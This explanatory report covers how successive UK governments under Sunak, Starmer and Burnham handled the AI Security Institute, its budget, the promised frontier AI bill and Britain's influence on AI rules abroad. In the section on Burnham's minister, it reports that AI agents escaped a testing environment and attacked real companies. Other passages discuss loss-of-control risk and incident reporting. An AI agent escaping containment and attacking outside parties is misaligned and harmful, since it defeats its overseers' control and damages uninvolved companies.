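# How changes of UK government affect AI safety policy and British influence on AI rules abroad

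## How British governments change and who makes AI policy

The United Kingdom set up the world's first government institute for testing advanced AI models and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three prime ministers have held office since then: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, until July 2024; Keir Starmer, of the Labour Party, until July 2026; and then Andy Burnham, also Labour. Whether a British AI safety policy outlasts the prime minister who made it depends partly on the constitution. A new prime minister can undo some of a predecessor's decisions almost immediately, but can undo others only by winning votes in Parliament. This matters to foreign governments and AI companies, which have to decide how much weight to give a British commitment.

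Most of this policy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. A model at the frontier one year falls behind it the next, so anyone drafting a law on frontier AI needs a fixed test for which models it covers, such as the computing power used in training.

Under Sunak, "AI safety" covered deliberate misuse of models, loss of human control over them and wider harm to society. In February 2025 Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By "security" it meant a narrower set of serious risks, including weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime, but not bias or free speech. The two terms have always overlapped. An AI system that escapes its operators' control is both a safety failure and a security incident. The Otago Daily Times reported that Burnham, speaking at the United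 Nations in September 2026, praised the Security Institute for its work on "AI safety".

### Two ways to replace a prime minister

The King appoints as prime minister whoever can command the confidence of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament. *Appointment of prime ministers and the role of the King*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes two routes to the job. One is a general election, which must be held at least every five years. Voters elect members of Parliament (MPs), and if one party wins a clear majority, its leader becomes prime minister. Labour won such a majority in July 2024, with 411 seats. Sunak left office on 5 July, and Labour, which had a different manifesto, took over every ministerial post.

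A governing party with a majority can also change the prime minister without a general election, by choosing a new leader mid-term. Sunak took office this way after Liz Truss announced her resignation on 20 October 2022. He became Conservative leader on 24 October and prime minister the next day. This is now the usual route. Adding Burnham to the list in the Open University's *How do you become British Prime Minister* gives six changes of prime minister since the Brexit referendum of June 2016, and all except Starmer's took place between elections.

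Keir Starmer's departure followed a slump in his ratings. He had also appointed Peter Mandelson, a friend of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as ambassador to Washington, then sacked him in September 2025. In the local elections of May 2026 Labour lost more than 1,100 council seats in England, while Reform UK, Nigel Farage's anti-immigration party, won more than 1,450, according to Outlook India's *Keir Starmer Won A Historic Majority* (2026). More than 80 Labour colleagues called on Starmer to resign, and the health secretary, Wes Streeting, left the government. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, could not stand for leader because he had no seat in the Commons. Josh Simons, the Labour MP for Makerfield, gave up his seat so that Burnham could contest it, and Burnham won the by-election on 18 June.

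The day after that vote Starmer still said he would stand in any leadership contest. By Monday 22 June he had changed his mind, telling reporters that he had heard his MPs' answer and accepted it "with good grace", according to Dunya News' *Keir Starmer announces resignation as UK prime minister* (2026). Burnham had no opponent, and 379 of the 403 Labour MPs nominated him, according to ABC7's *Andy Burnham set to become UK prime minister after Keir Starmer resignation* (2026). He became party leader on 17 July and prime minister on 20 July. Responsibility for British AI policy changed hands because of council elections, an ambassador and a by-election, none of which had to do with AI.

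Britain has no acting prime ministers, and a government keeps its full powers while the governing party picks a new leader. Haddon's *Labour leadership uncertainty highlights growing ignorance about the UK's constitution* adds that Boris Johnson's ministers decided in 2022 to announce no new policy during this interval, whereas Theresa May kept making significant policy after she had said she would leave. In 2026 the interval lasted four weeks. Halfway through it, on 8 July, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, answered MPs' questions, as recorded in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Two weeks later, Burnham had abolished her department.

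There is dispute over whether a prime minister who takes office mid-term has the right to change course. Craig (2026), in *Uncomfortable, But Not Unconstitutional*, argues that a vote at a general election both elects a local MP and gives a mandate to an "executive slate", the team that stands on the party's manifesto. As evidence, he cites the party names and emblems on ballot papers, and a rule under which the death of a candidate during the campaign forces a fresh poll only if that candidate stood for a registered party. Earlier mid-term prime ministers, from John Major to Sunak, had all belonged to the slate at the previous election, but Burnham had not even been a candidate. Craig thinks this makes Burnham's position politically weaker than theirs, though still fully constitutional.

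Haddon, in *Does Andy Burnham have a mandate?*, puts less weight on the election. She argues that Burnham's constitutional mandate comes from the confidence of MPs, and that he has to maintain his political mandate, like any of his predecessors. On either view, Burnham has every legal power Starmer had and a strong reason to rely on the 2024 manifesto, which voters endorsed and which contains a promise on AI. Before taking office, he ruled out an early election and promised to "work to the 2024 manifesto", as Eastern Eye's *Burnham rules out snap election if he becomes prime minister* reported.

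Ministers also change jobs when the prime minister stays. Starmer reshuffled his cabinet after Angela Rayner resigned as deputy prime minister in September 2025. By the Institute for Government's count, 12 of the 27 people attending cabinet changed jobs, including the technology secretary.

### What a successor can undo

Strictly speaking, nothing binds a British government permanently. UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* states the rule that "No Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change". The Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023) explains that all Acts have the same rank, and that a clause written to protect an Act from repeal could itself be repealed. But some commitments are more trouble for a successor to undo than others.

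An Act of Parliament gives a policy the most protection from a change of government. Ministers must obey it until Parliament passes another Act, which requires public debates and votes in both the Commons and the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. The Lords can delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop a determined Commons. Lawyers say that a body or duty based on an Act has a statutory footing. The strength of that footing depends on the Act's wording. If a minister "must" require test results from AI companies, a successor who dislikes the policy has to get Parliament to repeal the duty, but if the minister "may" require them, the successor can leave the power unused.

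A spending settlement is much weaker. *Spending reviews* (Talbot, 2021) describes the exercise as a government's statement of what it intends to spend, usually over three years. After winning in 1997, Labour kept to the outgoing Conservative chancellor's plans because it had promised to before the election. Burnham, by contrast, scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme in his first week and redirected the money to a tax cut on electricity bills, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). A former minister then disclosed that nobody had ever costed the scheme. A team that already has staff and equipment is harder to wind up than a plan, but for practical rather than legal reasons.

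Departments are easier still to change. A prime minister can create, merge or abolish them with few limits and without asking Parliament first. The usual formality, set out in the Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes*, is an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, which generally stands unless MPs object. The Ministry of Defence has kept its present form since 1964, but digital and industrial policy have moved between departments, and later governments abolished or restructured all three departments that Theresa May created in 2016. Reorganising a department need not end the work inside it. For example, the government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists the AI Security Institute among the things moving to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

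Manifesto promises have no legal force. Brass, in *What is the Constitutional Status of Manifesto Commitments?*, notes that a pledge neither binds Parliament nor alters how courts read a statute. But under the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, the Lords do not vote down a bill that the governing party promised in its last manifesto. The Institute for Government's *What is a manifesto?* adds that they also refrain from amendments that would wreck the bill's purpose. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", so a bill that did this should have the same protection under Burnham as under Starmer, though the promise obliges neither to introduce one. A new leader can also interpret a manifesto loosely. Labour's ruled out new oil and gas licences in the North Sea, yet Burnham was reportedly open to them. His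 deputy leader, Lucy Powell, called this "more a change of emphasis" than of policy, according to LBC's *Andy Burnham will 'be bold' while sticking to Labour Party manifesto*.

Either the government or a company can walk away from a voluntary agreement. At Bletchley, AI companies committed to share their models with governments before public release, but no law compelled them to. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the 2024 election, criticised this arrangement in a BBC interview that February, which Time later quoted. He promised to replace it with a "statutory code" and to "compel by law" the release of test results. Without such a code, a new prime minister has to keep the companies willing to cooperate.

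International declarations, such as the one governments signed at Bletchley, are statements of intent. Parliament has a formal role before Britain ratifies a treaty, but none when a minister signs a declaration. A successor can therefore ignore a declaration without repealing or announcing anything. In practice few would bother to renounce one, so how easily a commitment can be undone is only a rough guide to how long it lasts. For example, the technology department, which the Conservatives created, survived their defeat by Labour but ended when Labour changed its own leader.

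### Who has held the AI brief

For most of the period since 2021, AI policy has been the responsibility of a secretary of state, a senior minister who runs a department and sits in cabinet. Under Johnson, the minister for digital and culture held this responsibility and worked with the business department. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe how Johnson kept May's "agile" approach and relabelled it "pro-innovation". Existing regulators would oversee how AI was used, and nobody would regulate the models themselves. His government's National AI Strategy concentrated on issues such as bias and transparency, with proposals for work on catastrophic risk in a section near the end.

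| Prime minister | Minister responsible for AI | Department | Main AI safety step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson (July 2019 to September 2022) | Oliver Dowden; Nadine Dorries from September 2021 | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | National AI Strategy, September 2021 |
| Liz Truss (September to October 2022) | Michelle Donelan | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | None |
| Rishi Sunak (October 2022 to July 2024) | Michelle Donelan | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport; Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from February 2023 | AI Safety Institute and Bletchley summit, November 2023 |
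| Keir Starmer (July 2024 to July 2026) | Peter Kyle; Liz Kendall from September 2025 | DSIT | Renamed the institute and gave it a security remit, February 2025 |
| Andy Burnham (since July 2026) | Kanishka Narayan | Cabinet Office, jointly with Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Proposal for G20 principles on AI, September 2026 |

Narayan's post is an exception to this pattern. He was a junior minister in DSIT from September 2025 until the handover, and is now Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between two departments, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). He attends cabinet but is not a full cabinet minister. According to the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, he also leads a new AI Taskforce, whose chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly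 to the prime minister. The prime minister's office under Burnham has taken over a good part of AI policy, which was the responsibility of one secretary of state under Starmer.

### Five ways to influence rules abroad

A state that wants other countries to adopt its preferred rules for AI has, broadly, five means of getting there.

A large market gives its regulators influence abroad through companies. Foreign firms will follow the rules of a market that is too valuable to leave, and they may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to build a separate product for each country. Scholars call the European version of this the Brussels effect. With the AI Act, the EU is attempting the same for AI by requiring developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents if they want to sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

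Jurisdiction over companies is a state's power to give orders to a developer that has its headquarters, staff or computers on the state's territory. Ritchie and colleagues credit the United States with direct influence over the AI industry, and the EU with the power to shape markets. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014, so British and American law both apply to it to some extent.

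A state with technical expertise can offer knowledge that others lack. If it can test frontier models competently, it can publish methods and findings that other governments use, and its officials have influence when experts draft a standard. But expertise does not give it the power to force a company or a foreign ministry to act.

Convening means bringing governments and companies together. The host sets the agenda, chooses the guests and usually writes the first draft of whatever they sign. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain convene a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety four years after that deadline. He was the third prime minister after May, whose government had received the committee's report.

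Alliances let a state act through a partner's power. It may gain early access to information, run joint tests, or persuade a larger ally to adopt a rule that the ally can enforce on its own companies. But the state then depends on its partner, whose policy can change after an election. Burnham drew on both convening and alliances at the United Nations when he offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its close ties with the United States, a better relationship with the EU and decent relations with China and India.

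Each of these means depends on something a successor can change. A government generally needs legislation to use its market or its jurisdiction. Expertise needs funding that continues from one spending review to the next, and convening takes a good deal of a prime minister's time and interest. An alliance needs two governments to maintain all of these at once.

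## The AI Security Institute under three prime ministers

The AI Security Institute, a small organisation, has most of the British government's expertise in frontier AI. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government funded with £100 million. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. That team had recruited outsiders and let them work faster than a department normally could.

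Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Two months earlier he had written an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce's original brief had included helping Britain to build and use its own foundation models. Under Hogarth it concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models, and in September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. At Bletchley in November, Sunak turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute.

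The new institute was to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. Its tests were to cover misuse (for example, help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon), effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards and loss of human control. It was not a regulator and could not stop a company from releasing a model. Ritchie and colleagues describe the institute and the summit as Britain's response to ChatGPT, in contrast to the EU, which regulated the development of frontier models. Sunak had in effect decided to study the models first and consider a law later.

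Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. AI companies pay far more than the civil service, so the institute added a technical allowance to ordinary salaries and advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000 a year. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 by 2025. Staff who have worked at these companies know how they build and check their models, which helps them test those models, but they are also examining the work of former colleagues and perhaps of future employers.

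### Budgets since 2023

| Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce | Initial funding |
| June 2025 (Spending Review) | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| October 2025 (yearly plans) | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| October 2026 (Budget) | A further £120 million | Not stated |

Sunak's government promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Labour had made no such promise, but in June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

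In its research plans, published that October, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". The £240 million is the total for those four years. The institute therefore faced a 9% cash cut in 2026/27 and no rise for inflation after that, while the department's total research budget grew in real terms. The institute accounted for about 0.4% of that budget.

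Burnham's government reversed the squeeze on the institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, but does not specify the period. It spreads new money for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. If the £120 million also covers three years, the AI Security Institute will have about £100 million a year, two-thirds more than DSIT had planned.

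This is a lot by international standards. In November, Associated Press (2026) put the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. That ratio implies a British budget of around $80 million, or close to £60 million, so the comparison probably leaves out the new money.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, issued the day after Burnham gave evidence to a Commons committee on 30 November, credits the Budget with "another £500 million" for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street gave no breakdown. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) had come out on 28 October. The only sum in the published lists that is clearly tied to testing frontier models is the institute's £120 million, which is 24% of the £500 million, and some of it will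 go on research and standards.

The remainder is hard to reconstruct. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £154 million for cyber defences, £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) go out of control. In its *Budget Bytes*, the industry association techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security by adding the institute's money to the sums for biosecurity, a national "Cyber Shield" and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. None of these totals measures what Britain spends on testing AI models.

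### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). A few days earlier, at an international AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained about "hand-wringing" over safety, so the change could be seen as a gesture to Washington. Kyle gave a domestic reason in a written statement to MPs ten days after the announcement, saying that controlling AI's risks was a condition for the economic growth the government wanted from it. A minister repeated the statement in the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

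TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider social effects of AI models, as well as bias and freedom of speech. The renamed institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how people use AI to commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse. It also opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, offering outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

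The institute kept much of its original remit. According to Kyle's statement, as republished by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2025), it would keep working with frontier companies and would test models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download and run) or closed. Kyle also cited warnings in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, about what could happen if people did not direct AI systems. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which suggests it had not given up on safety in the older sense.

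Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, objected that the government had cut bias out of the remit and had not made clear who would take it on. Kyle was right about the people who tested models for dangerous capabilities, because they carried on as before. However, the government had also decided that bias was no longer the AI Security Institute's business. In the government's defence, British regulators already deal with discrimination where it happens, for example when an employer uses a biased program to sift job applications, whereas no regulator tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. But a regulator who looks only at the employer may never see the model that the employer bought.

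The change also went against a prediction made in July 2024 by Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. He said in GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* that Starmer would care less than Sunak about existential risk and more about short-term issues such as workers' rights and bias. Seven months later, Starmer's government removed bias from the institute's remit but kept catastrophic risks.

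Since then the emphasis has moved again, without a change of name, to risks that would have fitted Sunak's idea of safety. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, which the Cabinet Office published on 12 October 2026, describes loss of control as a risk that essential services should prepare for. By then the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and planning with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, for a major incident involving AI agents. One concern was that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

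### The computing projects Labour cancelled

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved about £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. Some £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, an "exascale" machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. The university had reportedly already spent £31 million on a building to house the machine.

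This affected the institute, because Sunak's government had promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, but its own funding continued. In January 2025, Buckley and Hüsch found in *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, written for the defence think tank RUSI, that safety and security no longer featured prominently in the government's AI plan, which concentrated on growth and British-owned capability. The plan still confirmed the institute's importance.

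Labour revived both cancelled projects ten months later, in the Spending Review of June 2025. Reeves pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and Civil Service World reported funding for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. Labour had evidently not objected to the projects in principle. In its first summer it was looking for large unspent sums, and a supercomputer that existed mainly as an announcement was easier to cancel than a team of researchers already at work.

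### Why three governments kept it

The institute's low cost clearly helped it survive. Its budget was £66 million a year, so closing it would have saved about a twentieth of what the Treasury could cut from its plans by shelving the computers. But governments do cut small programmes, and Buckley and Hüsch mention other reductions in AI research funding in the same months. Low cost also doesn't explain why Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, increased the institute's budget in 2026.

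Labour also had a use for the institute, because Kyle had promised in opposition to compel companies to release their test results, and the government would need people who could understand them. In *From Sunak to Starmer*, Scott Bade, another Eurasia Group analyst, expected Starmer to keep the standing that Sunak had won for Britain, "dialed down a peg or two", because AI governance had become a British niche. He was largely right about the institute. Support from both main parties therefore seems to have helped it survive, although their reasons differed. The Conservatives could point to it as an alternative to early legislation, while Labour could treat it as preparation for a law. The institute was also convenient for a government that wanted to put off deciding whether to legislate, as all three have done.

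The institute's technical reputation probably mattered more later. In July 2024 it was eight months old and had published little. By 2026 the Associated Press had described it as a body cited as a world leader. techUK, whose members include large AI companies, had asked for an increase in the institute's funding before the Budget and called it one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI. Industry support helps when a chancellor is choosing what to fund, but it is easier for a tester to win if it cannot block products. techUK's praise is therefore weak evidence that companies would welcome the institute if it had legal powers.

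Labour had already kept the institute for seven months under its old name, so the national security label cannot fully explain its survival. The institute's links with the security services also predated the new name. In November 2024, as Sims reported in *Security Matters* magazine, the then AI Safety Institute was among the partners in a new Laboratory for AI Security Research, alongside the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's scientists. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, served as the institute's interim director. The new name made these links more visible, and it probably made the settlement of June 2025 easier to defend in a review that favoured defence and security.

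Ministers also put pressure on the Alan Turing Institute, a research charity that depends heavily on government grants. Sunak's government had doubled its funding to £100 million, according to the March 2024 announcement *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, and Labour's January 2025 plan endorsed the institute. Six months later Kyle told it to concentrate on defence and national security and to change its leadership, with its funding in question if it did not. By then the AI Security Institute had already made the shift towards security that ministers wanted.

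Some of the people involved have also worked under more than one prime minister. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped Sunak set up the taskforce and prepare the Bletchley summit, and later wrote the recommendations on which Starmer largely based his AI plan. Jade Leung became Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 while she was the institute's chief technology officer. Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser, is now one of the institute's two directors. He and the other director, Nate Burnikell, signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November 2026.

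Political advisers normally lose their jobs when the prime minister leaves, so it is unusual for one to return under the other party to run a body he had advised on. De Zoete's appointment came well after Labour decided to keep the institute, so it cannot have caused that decision. Clifford is more likely to have influenced it, because he had helped to build the institute and the new government listened to him in the months when it was deciding what to keep.

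The institute seems most likely to have survived 2024 because it was cheap, already running and useful to Labour's plans. Its reputation and security work probably brought it more money afterwards. These advantages have not been tested under a government that thinks the work should not be done at all.

### What ministers can change without Parliament

No Act of Parliament mentions the institute. In June 2025 Civil Service World described it as a directorate of DSIT, a team of civil servants inside a department with no separate legal existence. The same month, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) described it as separating from government to become an arm's-length body, an organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day, but this did not happen. When Burnham abolished DSIT, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office with other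 parts of the department, although at the end of November 2026 the footer of its website still listed it as part of DSIT.

Ministers can therefore change the institute's remit by announcing the change, as Kyle did in Munich. MPs heard about it ten days later and had no vote. Ministers can also appoint the institute's directors and set their pay. Its budget is hardly more secure. DSIT described its figures for the years to 2030 as a guide, and kept the right to move money away from programmes that underspent or did not deliver the expected results.

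Two other bodies in the department's spending table show how much legal status matters. The UK Space Agency had a budget of £668 million in 2025/26, ten times the institute's. But it was an executive agency, a branch of a department with its own management, so ministers did not need an Act when they decided to merge it into DSIT from April 2026. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, is protected by a 2022 Act, and ministers cannot dissolve it in its first ten years without a new one. Its budget was planned to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30, but the Act does not guarantee that money, and a future chancellor could withhold it.

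One argument for leaving the institute in the civil service is that it can more easily work with the intelligence agencies and brief a prime minister in private. Another is that a statute written in 2023 might have fixed a list of risks that looked out of date by 2026. An Act could avoid that problem by stating the institute's purpose broadly and letting its directors choose the research. It could also require them to report to Parliament.

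They currently have no such duty, so what the public learns from the institute depends partly on ministers. The institute published the November 2026 letter, which warned Burnham about the growing risks from AI, because he asked it to. A prime minister who found a similar letter inconvenient could keep it private.

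## The frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government kept Boris Johnson's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators and did not plan a law on it. Under its March white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Information Commissioner would deal with AI that misused personal data, for example, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. All regulators would follow five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. The principles had no legal force, though ministers expected to eventually give regulators a duty to consider them.

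This approach suits general-purpose models badly, because they have no single obvious regulator. In February 2024 the government accepted that it would eventually need binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. It would legislate only if ministers themselves judged that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that they could find a targeted remedy, that companies could not be relied on to keep their voluntary commitments, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

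### Labour's promise and its postponements

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised, in the same sentence, "binding regulation" of AI companies and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The ban is now law, and Kanishka Narayan, Andy Burnham's AI minister, said he was proud of having introduced it in his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Sexually explicit deepfakes had identifiable victims and the ban had few opponents, while the regulation would have applied to a handful of large companies whose cooperation the government wanted.

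The promise became vaguer within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of about 40 bills did not include one on AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was more definite that November, when he told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within the next year. The law would turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The plan was modest, since it mostly required companies to do what they had already said they would do.

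Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) reports that a draft bill was due by the end of 2024, but none appeared. By February 2025, Labour sources had told reporters that the bill would not come before the summer. In June the press reported that Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, and had postponed it until the next parliamentary session. The session that had opened in July 2024 ran until spring 2026 instead of the usual year or so.

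In late 2025 ministers promised a consultation instead. Computer Weekly complained the following spring, some 20 months after the King's Speech, that it had still not begun. The article argued for a law covering AI across the whole economy. It also pointed out that the government itself had said new Acts were necessary for frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to let firms try out AI products under relaxed rules. Ministers had repeatedly agreed that legislation was needed but had not produced it.

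The 2026–27 session began without an AI bill, and Keir Starmer left office in July without ever having introduced one. Burnham therefore did not have to choose between adopting a bill already before Parliament and publicly dropping it.

### Burnham's minister keeps the option open

In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This condition is close to one of those the Conservatives set in February 2024. Neither government set a measurable point at which voluntary arrangements would count as having failed.

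Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and attacked real companies, and Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts. On 16 September Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne seemed to have heard that Narayan had written to his cabinet colleagues about AI regulation, but Narayan said he had not done so and had instead written an article for *The Times*.

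At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (quoted in Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The two remarks are consistent, since a minister can keep an option open and still decline to use it, but a company could have learned very little from them about what would lead to a British law.

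The October speech also contained Narayan's most developed argument for putting expertise before law. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until in 1833 it created an inspectorate with just four inspectors. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is true, but his example is a better argument for a bill than against one, because an Act of Parliament, the Factory Act of 1833, created the inspectors' jobs and gave them the right to enter mills. The AI Security Institute has no Act behind it and no right to enter companies' premises.

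### Does copyright law already ban frontier training?

Narayan had another reason for not wanting a bill. At the party conference he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. According to Breese, he said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it. He also said copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain using the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models.

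Training a model involves copying enormous quantities of text and images, much of it under copyright. British law allows people to copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission if the research is non-commercial, but this exception doesn't cover a company building a product. The company has to use material that it owns, that it has licensed, or that is out of copyright.

But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer with enough licensed material could legally train a frontier model in Britain. Buyers said that a developer who used unlicensed material would probably not be committing a crime, but would risk being sued by the copyright owners. Copyright therefore makes frontier training in Britain expensive and legally risky, but does not forbid it.

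Companies can also easily avoid it by training their models abroad. Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed Breese to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a London company, over its image generator. Getty originally claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, but by the time of the trial it had accepted that there was no evidence the training happened in Britain and dropped the claim. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, and Getty set out to appeal. As that judgment stands, a company can train a model abroad on unlicensed material and then offer it to British customers.

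This matters more for Narayan's argument than whether training is illegal. Labour promised to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and nearly all of those companies already train their models abroad. The risks ministers talk about, such as AI-assisted cyber-attacks or agents acting beyond their instructions, can reach Britain wherever a model was trained, so even a complete ban on training in Britain would leave them unchanged.

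Copyright is also a strange way to control dangerous technology, because it applies equally to a small model for writing advertisements and one that could help someone build a weapon. Companies can get round it by paying publishers. In December 2024 Labour itself proposed to let companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. If that had become law, much of Narayan's ban on superintelligence would have disappeared without anyone intending to lift it.

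### The clause in the cyber-security bill

Burnham's government has made one attempt to legislate on frontier AI, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security rules that operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, have had to follow since 2018. Starmer's government drew it up for other reasons, and it was already in the House of Lords when Narayan made his October speech. The same day, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that he was considering how the bill could cover loss of control over AI systems, including how organisations might report near misses.

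Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, saying they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Any duty to report incidents might fall on the hospitals and power companies that suffered them rather than on the AI companies.

A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and then set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under an Act).

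Two accounts of how much this would allow differ considerably. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, order them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If a power company or data centre relied on a particular model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" and come under the bill. Smith opposes these powers, partly because ministers introduced such broad measures at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving both Houses little time to examine them.

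Miller, writing for LBC in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He describes it as a power to gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and companies could still choose whether to report a near miss. In his account of the Commons debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of something the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company, HelmGuard, monitors its own AI agents and has an interest in the subject, but the minister's answer suggests that the government had not thought the clause through.

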